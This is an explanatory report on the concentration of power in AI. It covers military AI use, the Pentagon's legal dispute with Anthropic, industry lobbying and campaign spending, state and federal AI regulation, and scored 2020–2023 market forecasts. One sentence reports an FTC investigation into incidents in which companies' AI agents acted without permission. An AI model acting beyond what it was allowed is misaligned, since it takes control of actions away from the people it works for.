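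In Ukraine, AI is mostly used to keep drones on target when jamming cuts the radio link to the pilot, which often happens in the last few hundred metres. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025 that this raised the share of drones that hit from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. At the midpoints of those ranges, ten hits would take about 13 drones instead of 67. The rates come from people who build and fly the drones, who have reasons to be optimistic.

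The effect on the whole war was much smaller, at least at first. Bondar reported that about 10,000 of the roughly two million drones Ukraine bought in 2024 were AI-guided. If half a percent of drones hit their targets 75 percent of the time and the rest 15 percent, total hits rise by only about 2 percent. The share of guided drones has probably grown since, and Russia has fitted similar software to its own drones.

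The US military has also adopted general-purpose models. In July 2025 it signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. That December it opened GenAI.mil, a website that offers commercial chatbots to about three million personnel. Officials said that more than a million had used it within about two months, but the military has published no comparison of units with and without the tools.

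According to the Wall Street Journal, as cited by Brookings, the Defense Department used Claude through Palantir in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The reports do not establish what Claude did, which could have been anything from summarising documents to helping plan the raid. Special forces captured heads of state before such models existed, so the operation's success is poor evidence of what AI added.

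### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government that buys AI from a few companies can be limited by what a supplier allows. Brookings found that contractors had a part in 72 percent of the American government's fully operational AI uses for which there was information about the developer. The Pentagon ran into such a limit in February 2026, when Anthropic refused to remove restrictions on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons from its terms. TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'* says the Pentagon wanted Claude for those purposes. The Pentagon said publicly that it had no interest in either and only wanted the right to use the model for any lawful purpose.

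On 3 March the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two separate laws. The label can bar a company's products from government systems and from other contractors' work. Anthropic challenged the two decisions in different courts, which reached opposite results (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026).

In August, federal judge Rita Lin in California struck down the first decision as "unlawful retaliation" for Anthropic's public criticism (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Her order left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, but the Pentagon could not tell military contractors to stop unrelated business with Anthropic (Popular AI 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

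On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second decision by two votes to one. The two cases differ mainly in the wording of the laws. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the first law concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the second covers manipulation by "any person". The majority therefore did not need to find that Anthropic meant any harm. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the court relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer some government researchers' questions and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would breach its terms. The dissenting judge thought the second law also required malicious intent.

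The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the military's version of Claude once it was in use. The majority ruled that it was enough that Anthropic trains the model and so shapes what it will refuse to do. Every developer of a closed model does the same, so National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) warns that the ruling could apply to any American supplier whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants.

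The case was still open in late November. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear it, arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

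The Pentagon and Anthropic each had some power over the other. The Pentagon could turn to OpenAI, Google or xAI, and soon signed with OpenAI. But it gave itself until 30 September to end its work with Anthropic, almost seven months after declaring the company a risk, which suggests that Claude was hard to remove. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026) reports that Claude was already part of classified military systems and that Anthropic says its exclusion cost it billions of dollars in business. The company's quarterly revenue still more than tripled between the first and third quarters of the year. A smaller supplier that depended on defence contracts would have found it much harder to refuse, and a smaller country's army would have had fewer companies to turn to.

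### What opponents and citizens gained

In war, an advantage usually lasts only until the other side gets similar tools. Drone software spread to both armies in Ukraine within a few years. Citizens are less likely to get the tools their own government has, though some new technology does help them. Beraja and colleagues cite studies from many countries in which social media helped protest movements to organise. Their own results suggest that facial recognition favours the state, at least where the police face few legal limits.

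Some activists have used the same technology to identify law enforcement officers. *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* (2021) describes developers who built facial recognition to identify officers who hid their names while policing protests. One of them, in Portland, Oregon, learned that the city's ban on the technology did not apply to him because his use was private. In August 2025, Politico reported that a Netherlands-based activist and his volunteers had used AI to reconstruct the faces of masked ICE officers from video and named at least 20.

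Such projects give citizens an ability that once belonged to governments, and anonymity protects officers who break the rules. But the software is only one part of a surveillance system. Activists match faces against pictures that officers or their friends have posted online, while a government can search passport, visa and police photographs and arrest the person it finds.

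## How much political influence have AI companies gained?

AI companies spent record sums on American politics in 2026, but by December Congress had not passed the single national standard that much of the industry wanted in place of state AI laws. Companies had more success with the White House. In September, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary safety agreement that Meta's chief executive reportedly drafted. AI companies also fund opposing sides, so a gain for one is sometimes a loss for another.

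### Lobbying

OpenAI and Anthropic first reported federal lobbying in 2023, when each spent less than $300,000. In the first half of 2026 OpenAI spent $2.22 million and Anthropic $3.53 million, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which cites the Financial Times. Nvidia's lobbying spending rose from $640,000 in 2024 to about $6 million in 2025, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026).

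Older technology companies were already spending millions of dollars a year on lobbying before the AI boom. Facebook, now Meta, spent almost $20 million in 2020. *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Microsoft has spent at least $2 million in every quarter since 2021. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia each spent a record amount, totaling $5.79 million according to their filings. Meta spent $5.9 million that quarter, more than the three companies combined, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

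*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog group POGO, gives a higher third-quarter total for the same three companies, about $7.5 million, up 61 percent in a year. Infobae attributes the difference to reporting methods, because Nvidia uses the tax code's definition of lobbying and the other two use the lobbying law's. That makes the companies hard to compare, but it doesn't explain why two totals of the same three filings would differ. POGO probably also counted something else, such as fees that Nvidia paid to outside lobbying firms.

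All these sums are tiny for the companies. Anthropic's $2.11 million in the third quarter was about 0.012 percent of its revenue. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that a company's filing can list a bill without disclosing whether the company supports it, and that spending is not evidence that the company got what it wanted. Companies may even spend more because they are losing. POGO links the rise in 2026 to criticism from both parties and the prospect of regulation.

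The clearest recent case of successful lobbying depended on the personal access of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. After he had lobbied for months, the Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 accelerators to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, but none had shipped. Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China. By November, the decision had brought Nvidia little business and had prompted members of both parties to try to tighten the export rules.

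### Witnesses at hearings

Stanford HAI counted 5 witnesses at congressional hearings on AI in 2017, 18 in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. Industry's share of witnesses rose from 13 percent in the 2017–2018 Congress to 37 percent in the Congress that began in 2025, while the government's share fell from 35 to 10 percent and academia's from 26 to 15 percent. An "other" category, which includes civil society and nonprofit organisations, made up 38 percent in the latter Congress, although Stanford HAI calls industry the largest group.

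More industry witnesses means more access to lawmakers, but committees also call executives to criticise them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to testify in early December 2026, while lawmakers were demanding investigations of the company's chip sales to China. In a tally of industry witnesses, he would count the same as an engineer invited to explain how models work.

### Campaign money in 2026

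Most of the AI industry's campaign money went through two networks of super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts but may not coordinate their advertising with candidates. The table's figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Two of the races in the first row were still undecided at the time.

| Network | Main backers | What it wants | Spending | Candidates who won |
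|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman | Light regulation, one national rulebook | at least $54 million | 41 of 48 |
| Public First | Anthropic and other advocates of AI safety | Stricter oversight | more than $63 million | 10 of 17 |

According to a tracker run by the writer Molly White, AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The networks' combined total is higher, at about $117 million, probably because it also includes state races and general advertising.

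Leading the Future's success rate is weak evidence of influence because many of its candidates were in safe seats. If a committee backs 40 candidates who each have a 95 percent chance of winning, about 38 will win even if its money has no effect. Close races are a better test, but few isolate the effect of AI money. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that the side backed by crypto or AI committees lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. The two industries spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races, but more than $64 million of that was crypto money in the Ohio Senate race. Democrats also did unusually well nationally, so many Republicans would have lost whoever paid for their advertising.

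AI committees spent most of their money in primaries, where fewer people vote and the result often decides who wins the seat. HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) cites an Intercept analysis that found the two networks had put $50.7 million into primaries by late October and only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general-election races.

Their largest fight was a Democratic primary in New York that June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's law on frontier models, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who held similar views and had also campaigned on AI safety. The result was a defeat for a prominent opponent of Leading the Future, though the advertising may not have decided the race.

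Leading the Future also lost support because of the victory. Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped a planned $25 million donation after employees protested. In Florida, the network spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship and then endorsed state AI regulation that its donors opposed. Its largest effort in a competitive general election also failed. Two committees linked to the network spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina whose Democratic opponent called her "Data Center Darline".

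Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". That isn't true of the networks, since Public First outspent Leading the Future. His claim would be closer to true if it covered all donations by technology investors. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million in all, mainly to Republicans. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million on the election, according to NDTV Profit, but he has many interests besides AI.

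### Federal pre-emption of state laws

State legislatures passed 150 AI laws in 2025, up from fewer than ten in 2020. Companies that operate nationwide would prefer one set of rules, which Congress could provide by pre-empting (overriding) state laws. The industry has sought pre-emption since 2025 with little success.

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Republicans revived the idea that November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). In December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband funds. In June 2026, a more modest House draft proposed preempting state laws for three years (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*), and 203 state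 lawmakers from 42 states opposed it.

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would stop states from imposing new risk transparency, audit and incident reporting duties on developers. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-author, proposed in November to let stricter state laws stand. Her proposal would set a national minimum but leave companies subject to differing state rules above it.

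Opponents of a bill in Congress have many chances to stop it. This helps companies avoid federal AI rules but makes it harder for them to get Congress to override state laws. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and from January 2027 Democrats will control both chambers.

### Disputes in the states

Industry opposition to state AI laws has had mixed results. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 although the CCIA, a technology trade group, had asked him to veto it. Colorado's 2024 law required companies to guard against discrimination by AI in areas such as hiring and housing, and both xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a replacement based mainly on notifying people. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the privacy group EPIC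 thought the new law removed many safety and testing requirements.

In Utah, a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents cleared a House committee without dissent. It died in the Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. This helped developers who disliked the bill, but it does not prove that they influenced the White House, because officials may have been acting on their own views. The bill's Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, then unseated a state senator in a primary with 69.5 percent of the vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Fiefia plans to reintroduce the bill.

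New York and California passed laws on frontier models after companies won concessions. The New York bill that Bores co-wrote originally barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. After lobbying by technology companies and investors, Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. The agreed version relies on disclosure and incident reports, and cuts the maximum fine to $3 million.

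In California, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed a 2024 bill that would have made developers legally responsible for taking reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed a narrower bill, SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed. It requires large developers to disclose their safety practices and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. AI companies failed to prevent regulation but avoided the strictest version. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI dropped its opposition to a newer set of California safety bills.

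### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the accord calls for each company to have internal controls on its models, a team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that oversees the arrangement. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign.

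The accord is not legally enforceable. It also sets no common testing method and appoints no auditor, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so each company can choose its own method and auditor. AI Central, a newsletter critical of the labs, argues that all six companies already had these controls and that the accord falls short of what some of them had publicly demanded. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, for example, had called for slower development and for outside evaluators working inside the labs.

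Meta seems to have gained the most from the Trump AI accord. Mark Zuckerberg had suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that he pitched the idea of an accord to Trump at a state dinner and then drafted the text. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) gives a similar account, citing an unnamed source. If the reports are right, the head of a regulated company wrote the government's main statement on AI safety within about a week, and lobbying totals would barely reflect that influence.

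The accord could matter more later because its text suggests that legislators might turn these steps into law. AI Central argues that the law would then contain rules that the signatories wrote and already meet, while smaller developers would have to pay for new auditors and oversight teams. That is plausible, but a Democratic Congress may not start from this text, since Senator Elizabeth Warren called the accord "a recipe for disaster".

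### Investigations and data centres

The accord did not protect its signatories from investigation. A day after the signing, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over incidents in which their agents had acted without permission. It later sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas demanding documents and answers. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has described the labs' campaign for safety rules as a way to shut out competitors.

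Companies have also met strong resistance to data centres, which many residents blame for higher electricity bills. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026, according to Stan. An exit poll found that two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good. So many defeats at once make it harder for developers to find another site where people want the project.

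### The European Union

Most of this evidence comes from the United States, partly because American law requires lobbyists and political committees to publish their spending. The EU's register depends on companies' own yearly estimates. Using that register, two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, estimated in October 2025 that the digital industry spends €151 million a year on lobbying, up from €113 million in 2023. They counted the equivalent of 890 full-time lobbyists, more than the 720 members of the European Parliament. These totals cover lobbying on all subjects, so the amount spent on AI is unknown.

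Companies got some of the changes they wanted to the EU's AI Act, but not all. Time magazine reported in 2023 that OpenAI had told EU officials the year before that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 were not high-risk in themselves. The final law doesn't automatically treat them as high-risk, but it gives their developers a separate set of duties. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including ASML and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the law's main obligations. The duties for general-purpose models took effect on schedule that August. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the voluntary code that explains how to meet them. Meta refused, but it still has to meet the duties. In November the European Commission did propose delaying the rules for high-risk uses by up to 16 months.

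## How did the forecasts of 2020–2023 turn out?

The best-known forecasts were mostly right about who could afford to build leading models but mostly wrong about who would win. Universities fell further behind companies, as two researchers warned in 2020. Sam Altman called competing with OpenAI hopeless, but less than two years later several new companies were within months of matching its best models. Open-weight models, which a Google engineer expected to overtake OpenAI, were still behind in 2026.

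### Choosing and scoring the forecasts

This section covers seven statements from 2020 to 2023 that people on the two sides often cite. Most of them predicted concentration. *The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) found that a lack of computing power was pushing lower-ranked universities out of AI research. Altman's essay *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021) predicted that power would shift from workers to owners of capital. In spring 2023, Anthropic told investors that the leading companies would soon be out of reach, according to AIwire's *AI Startup Anthropic Pursues $5B Investment for OpenAI Showdown* (2023). In India that June, Altman made his remark about competing with OpenAI. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) argued that the economics of the best models favoured a single producer. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority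 (CMA) published a report on the same market in September 2023.

The diffusion camp's most famous forecast is a leaked internal Google memo. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published it in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* and said they disagreed with it. Fortune (2023) identified the author as Luke Sernau, a senior engineer.

The table quotes each forecast and gives an outcome that would have made it right and the nearest measurement available by late 2026. "Mixed" means the forecast holds on one fair reading and fails on another. "Not yet testable" means its deadline has not passed or nobody has measured the outcome well enough. For forecasts without a deadline, the table uses the end of 2026, by which time developers had replaced their best models many times.

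| Forecast | Author's words | What would make it right | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed and Wahed, 2020 | AI is "increasingly shaped by a small number of organizations" | Universities keep losing ground to companies | Governments and universities owned about 60% of AI supercomputing in 2019 and 15% in 2025 | Right |
| Altman, 2021 | Within five years, programs "will read legal documents and give medical advice" | People use AI for both by March 2026 | They do | Right |
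| Altman, 2021 | "Even more power will shift from labor to capital" | AI lowers workers' share of income | The American share is at a record low, but the cause is unclear | Not yet testable |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Leaders "will be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles" | No outsider matches the leaders of 2025–2026 in later generations | Those generations are only beginning | Not yet testable |
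| Altman, 2023 | "It's totally hopeless to compete with us on training foundation models" | No newcomer gets close to OpenAI | Three companies founded in 2023 were within a year of the best model in June 2026 | Mixed |
| Vipra and Korinek, 2023 | "the most capable models will have a tendency towards natural monopoly" | One company, or very few, can sustain a leading model | Two companies were level in June 2026, and the next two were about six months behind | Mixed |
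| Vipra and Korinek, 2023 | Behind the frontier, "we expect competition to be quite intense" | Many developers and falling prices | Seven developers were five to eleven months behind, and prices fell steeply | Right |
| Sernau, 2023 | "Open source alternatives can and will eventually eclipse them" | Open-weight models overtake OpenAI's | They trailed the best closed models by about four months | Wrong |
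| Sernau, 2023 | "the one clear winner in all of this is Meta" | Meta leads because others build on its models | Its open models fell far behind, and its next main model was closed | Wrong |

The CMA's report has no row because it set out what would help or harm competition without predicting which would happen. Akimitsu points out that it covered models and treated compute only as a barrier to entry, so it largely left out the most concentrated layers. The CMA's April 2024 update came closer to a warning about the whole supply chain, describing more than 90 partnerships and investments involving the same few large technology companies.

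### Catching up with OpenAI

Altman's remark was narrower than it sounds. Rajan Anandan, a venture capitalist and former head of Google in India, asked him how an Indian start-up might build a foundation model, a large model that others can adapt to many uses. Outlook Business' *5 Major Shifts In AI Landscape Since Sam Altman's Last Visit* reports that the question was about a small team with $10 million. Altman advised against trying and then, according to DailyAI, said it was founders' job to try anyway. Zee News presented his answer as a judgement on all of India, and the chief executive of the Indian company Tech Mahindra publicly accepted the challenge.

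The forecast was wrong as a claim about everyone, since DeepSeek, Moonshot and xAI, all founded in 2023, were eight to eleven months behind the leader by June 2026. It has held at the frontier for a team with $10 million, and no Indian company is among the nine developers within a year of the best model.

DeepSeek's V3 model does not clearly contradict the narrower claim. The company reported spending only about $5.6 million on the model's final training run in 2024, but that figure excludes earlier research and experiments, and DeepSeek already had thousands of chips and an experienced staff. In February 2025 Altman said people had perhaps taken his remark out of context, according to Storyboard18. He still thought staying at the frontier of pre-trained models was expensive, but said smaller models and reasoning models had become "doable".

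Access to capital is one reason the broad forecast failed. By spring 2023 Anthropic had raised $704 million in its first two funding rounds. It was then seeking another $300 million at a valuation of $4.1 billion, and hoped to raise $5 billion over the next two years. Three years later it raised $65 billion in a single round, at a valuation above OpenAI's (O'Brien, 2026, *Anthropic vaults to a $965 billion valuation with new funding*). OpenAI had raised $122 billion that spring (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), and xAI merged with the much larger SpaceX. So small firms did catch up with OpenAI, but by then they were no longer small.

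The other reason is that repeating a known result costs less than finding it. A follower knows that the result is possible and can skip many failed experiments. It can also train a model on the output of a stronger one, which is called distillation. In 2025, Altman named distillation as one of the main advances since his first visit.

Willison quotes Altman's estimate from the same year that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. The general trend is real, but Altman's example compared a large model with a small one. He cited a 150-fold drop in price between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. That matches the much smaller GPT-4o mini, which cost 1/200 as much as GPT-4 for input and 1/100 as much for output. The full GPT-4o cost about a sixth as much as GPT-4 for input.

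Anthropic's investor document described a planned model, "Claude-next", that would be ten times as powerful as the best then available, take 10²⁵ operations to train and cost a billion dollars. Anthropic expected that much compute to put it at the frontier, but Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had already used about twice as much for GPT-4. Three years later, DeepSeek used almost exactly the planned amount for V4-Pro, which was about ten months behind the leading models in June 2026.

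That doesn't settle Anthropic's forecast, which was about the generations after the best models of 2025 and 2026. It referred to "companies", so OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could keep trading the lead without making it wrong. To disprove it, an outsider would have to match them with a later model. Meta came closest in 2026, when it went from 168 Arena points behind to fourth place on Epoch AI's index. But it was still nearly six months behind, and few other outsiders have as much money to spend. The forecast also came from a document meant to help Anthropic raise billions of dollars, which gave the company a reason to tell investors that the next few years would be decisive.

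### The case for a natural monopoly

A natural monopoly is a market that one producer can supply more cheaply than several. Vipra and Korinek expected the market for the best models to tend towards natural monopoly because training costs a great deal and each additional use costs little. If training costs *F*, each use costs *c*, and a company sells *q* uses, its average cost is *F*/*q* + *c*. If several companies split the market, each spreads *F* over fewer uses, so its average cost is higher.

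The strength of this effect depends on the size of the market relative to the cost of training. In this invented example, a unit of use costs $2 to supply.

| Training cost | Total units sold | Average cost, one producer | Average cost, five equal producers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1 billion | $3.00 | $7.00 |
| $10 billion | 100 billion | $2.10 | $2.50 |

In the first row, five producers cost more than twice as much per unit as one. In the second, they cost only 19 percent more, because the market grew ten times as much as the cost of training did. Something like the second case seems to have happened. Anthropic's revenue grew more than 100-fold between 2023 and 2025, while xAI used about 24 times as much compute for Grok 4 as OpenAI had for GPT-4.

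The cost of serving each customer may also be higher than Vipra and Korinek assumed. Anthropic spent about 57 percent of its 2026 revenue on computing and infrastructure, although that probably includes training as well as serving customers. If much of the spending went to serving customers, a larger company has less of a cost advantage.

But the forecast could still come true, because the leading developers' sales do not yet cover all their spending. Fortune (2026) reported in May that Anthropic expected to become cash-flow positive only by 2028, having pushed the target back as its computing costs rose. If investors stopped covering the difference, fewer companies could afford to build leading models. The two economists also wrote that the market might end up with either a single leading producer or a small number of them, and since early 2024 only three companies have held the record on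 Epoch AI's index.

Some of their reasoning about market entry has held up. Drawing on earlier research about first movers, they judged that OpenAI would keep its early advantage only by investing heavily in products, marketing and distribution. ChatGPT has since lost more than 20 percentage points of its share of chatbot website visits, mostly to Google, which had better distribution, and to Anthropic. They also expected a shortage of researchers to hold newcomers back, because new companies would have to hire from the leaders. But researchers could also leave the leaders to start competitors, as former OpenAI employees did when they founded Anthropic.

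These forecasts were less accurate on prices and applications. One concern was that developers were offering chatbots below cost to win customers and might raise prices later, but the price of a given level of ability kept falling. Another was that Microsoft and Google might be starting to form a duopoly, since both charged $30 per user per month for AI assistants in their office software. But by Menlo Ventures' estimate, start-ups received most of the business spending on AI applications in 2025, though Microsoft still led among large companies.

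The paper also noted that the chip industry was already highly concentrated, with bottlenecks along its supply chain, but suggested that high profits and government subsidies might attract new suppliers. By 2026 ASML still had no competitor in extreme-ultraviolet scanners and TSMC had about 90 percent of advanced packaging, so the part of the AI industry closest to a monopoly was the supply of inputs to the models.

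### Open models and the Google memo

Sernau wrote his memo a few weeks after someone leaked the parameters of Meta's LLaMA model. Volunteers quickly adapted LLaMA to follow instructions, run on laptops and answer in the style of ChatGPT. One project, Vicuna, reported a training cost of $300.

Much of this speed came from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a way to adjust a model without storing a new version of every parameter. If part of a model is a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, or about 16.8 million, LoRA stores the changes to it as two grids of 4,096 by 8 that multiply together to give the full set of changes. The two grids contain 65,536 numbers, 256 times fewer. Anyone with a good graphics card could therefore adapt a model in hours. But someone first had to pay to train the original model, and in this case Meta did.

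Sernau concluded that free models would soon be as good as Google's and OpenAI's. Some of his evidence came from tests in which people compared answers. In one, users preferred a model called Koala to ChatGPT, or had no preference, more than half the time. Koala could get that result even if many more users preferred ChatGPT. For example, if 45 percent preferred ChatGPT, 25 percent preferred Koala and 30 percent had no preference, the combined figure for Koala would be 55 percent.

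Vipra and Korinek answered the memo within months. They cited research showing that models trained to imitate ChatGPT matched it on general questions but lacked its range and depth. Sernau also argued that developers could improve small models so quickly that large ones would lose their advantage. The strongest open-weight models of 2026 instead come from developers that train large models from scratch, such as Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek.

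Sernau expected open models to eclipse OpenAI's unless OpenAI changed its stance on open source. OpenAI released open-weight models in August 2025, and Google had begun to do so the year before. But both kept their strongest models closed and stayed ahead of the open ones, so these releases don't explain why the forecast failed.

Sernau also doubted that people would pay for a restricted product when they could have a comparable free one. Anthropic's quarterly revenue of almost $17 billion is strong evidence against this, at least while open models lag by several months. A company that downloads a model still has to pay for hardware and engineers, or pay someone else to host it. Most people never compare models and use the app or cloud service they already have. But on OpenRouter, where switching is easy, Chinese models, many of them open-weight, had most of the traffic in July 2026.

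Still, Sernau was right that secrecy would not protect a leader for long. His memo argued that researchers who changed jobs took what they knew with them, and rivals have usually matched leading models within months. He was also right that many small developers would adapt other companies' models. By 2025, developers outside the top twenty had more than half of the downloads on Hugging Face. But he was wrong to expect that people who could cheaply adapt a model could also build the next one.

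### Universities and workers

Ahmed and Wahed made the most successful forecast, though they mainly measured what had already happened. They collected 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences and studied what changed after 2012, when a neural network trained on graphics chips won a well-known image-recognition contest. They used 47 conferences outside AI to estimate who would have published at the ten AI conferences if the network had not won.

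Large technology companies published about 44 more papers a year at each AI conference than the estimate, and the top 50 universities about 40 more. Universities ranked 201 to 300 published about 14 fewer, and those ranked 301 to 500 about 6 fewer. The companies' gains came mainly from papers written with academics, which rose about five times as much as papers the companies wrote alone. When the researchers reran the analysis as if the change had come in 2009, they found no effect, which makes it less likely that an older trend explains the result. They acknowledged that companies might have moved staff from other fields into AI, which would make the effect look larger than it was.

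The gap between companies and universities has since widened, as feared. By 2025, universities working alone produced almost none of the notable models. A new count of conference papers might not show this, because the leading companies now publish less about their models. A fall in companies' share of papers might reflect secrecy rather than better access to compute for universities.

Altman's 2021 essay contains one forecast with a clear deadline, that programs would read legal documents and give medical advice within five years. Chatbots were doing both long before March 2026. In January 2026, OpenAI said that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health. The forecast was fairly easy to meet because it didn't require the advice to be as good as a doctor's.

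Altman's prediction about labour and capital is much harder to score. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put workers' share of business output at about 54 percent in late 2025, the lowest since its records began in 1947. But the share had been falling since about 2000, and nine in ten executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues said AI had not affected employment at their firms. He also warned that most people would end up worse off if public policy did not adapt. In *Moore's Law for Everything*, republished by the Lifeboat Foundation, he proposed taxing companies and land and sharing the proceeds. No country has adopted such a plan, but it is too early to test his warning.

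### What the verdicts can show

Most of the failed forecasts applied a fact about one activity to another. Sernau saw that adapting a model was cheap and expected building one to be cheap too. Altman saw that building the best model was expensive and spoke as if that would stop every challenger. The forecasts that did best were narrower. Ahmed and Wahed wrote about access to compute, which stayed scarce. Vipra and Korinek were right to separate the frontier from the models behind it, and their paper on natural monopoly contained one of the most accurate forecasts of diffusion.

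Nine verdicts are too few to show which side forecasts better. Both of Sernau's scored forecasts failed, but someone who is right half the time would get two independent forecasts wrong a quarter of the time, and his two were not independent. People also remember these statements because they were bold. A cautious forecast that three to ten companies would stay close might have scored better, but few would have quoted it.

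Several forecasters also wanted to influence events. Altman had a reason to discourage competitors, and Sernau wanted Google to release small open models. Google later did so, and a reasonable warning can look wrong afterwards if a company acts on it.

The results also depend on when the forecasts are scored. In January 2024 no rival had passed GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index, so Altman's remark would probably have counted as right. In August 2024 Sernau would have looked nearly right, because the best open-weight model was 7 Arena points behind the best closed one. By March 2026 that gap had grown to 49 points.

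## How do the two camps read the same record?

The two camps mostly accept the same figures. The diffusion camp agrees that one company dominates accelerators, and the centralization camp agrees that the price of a given level of AI has fallen. The camps disagree mainly about whether today's competition will last and whether AI will remain a tool that people direct.

### Why competition might not last

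Korinek and Vipra revised their 2023 paper on natural monopoly in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), after rivals had caught up with OpenAI. They counted 16 labs with models better than the original GPT-4 and found that prices barely covered the cost of running the models. They still saw a tendency towards concentration, because online platforms had gone through a similar stage in the early 2000s. Many companies entered those markets and lost money for years, until the losses drove most of them out and the few survivors could charge monopoly prices. If AI follows the same path, the current competition is not evidence against a later monopoly.

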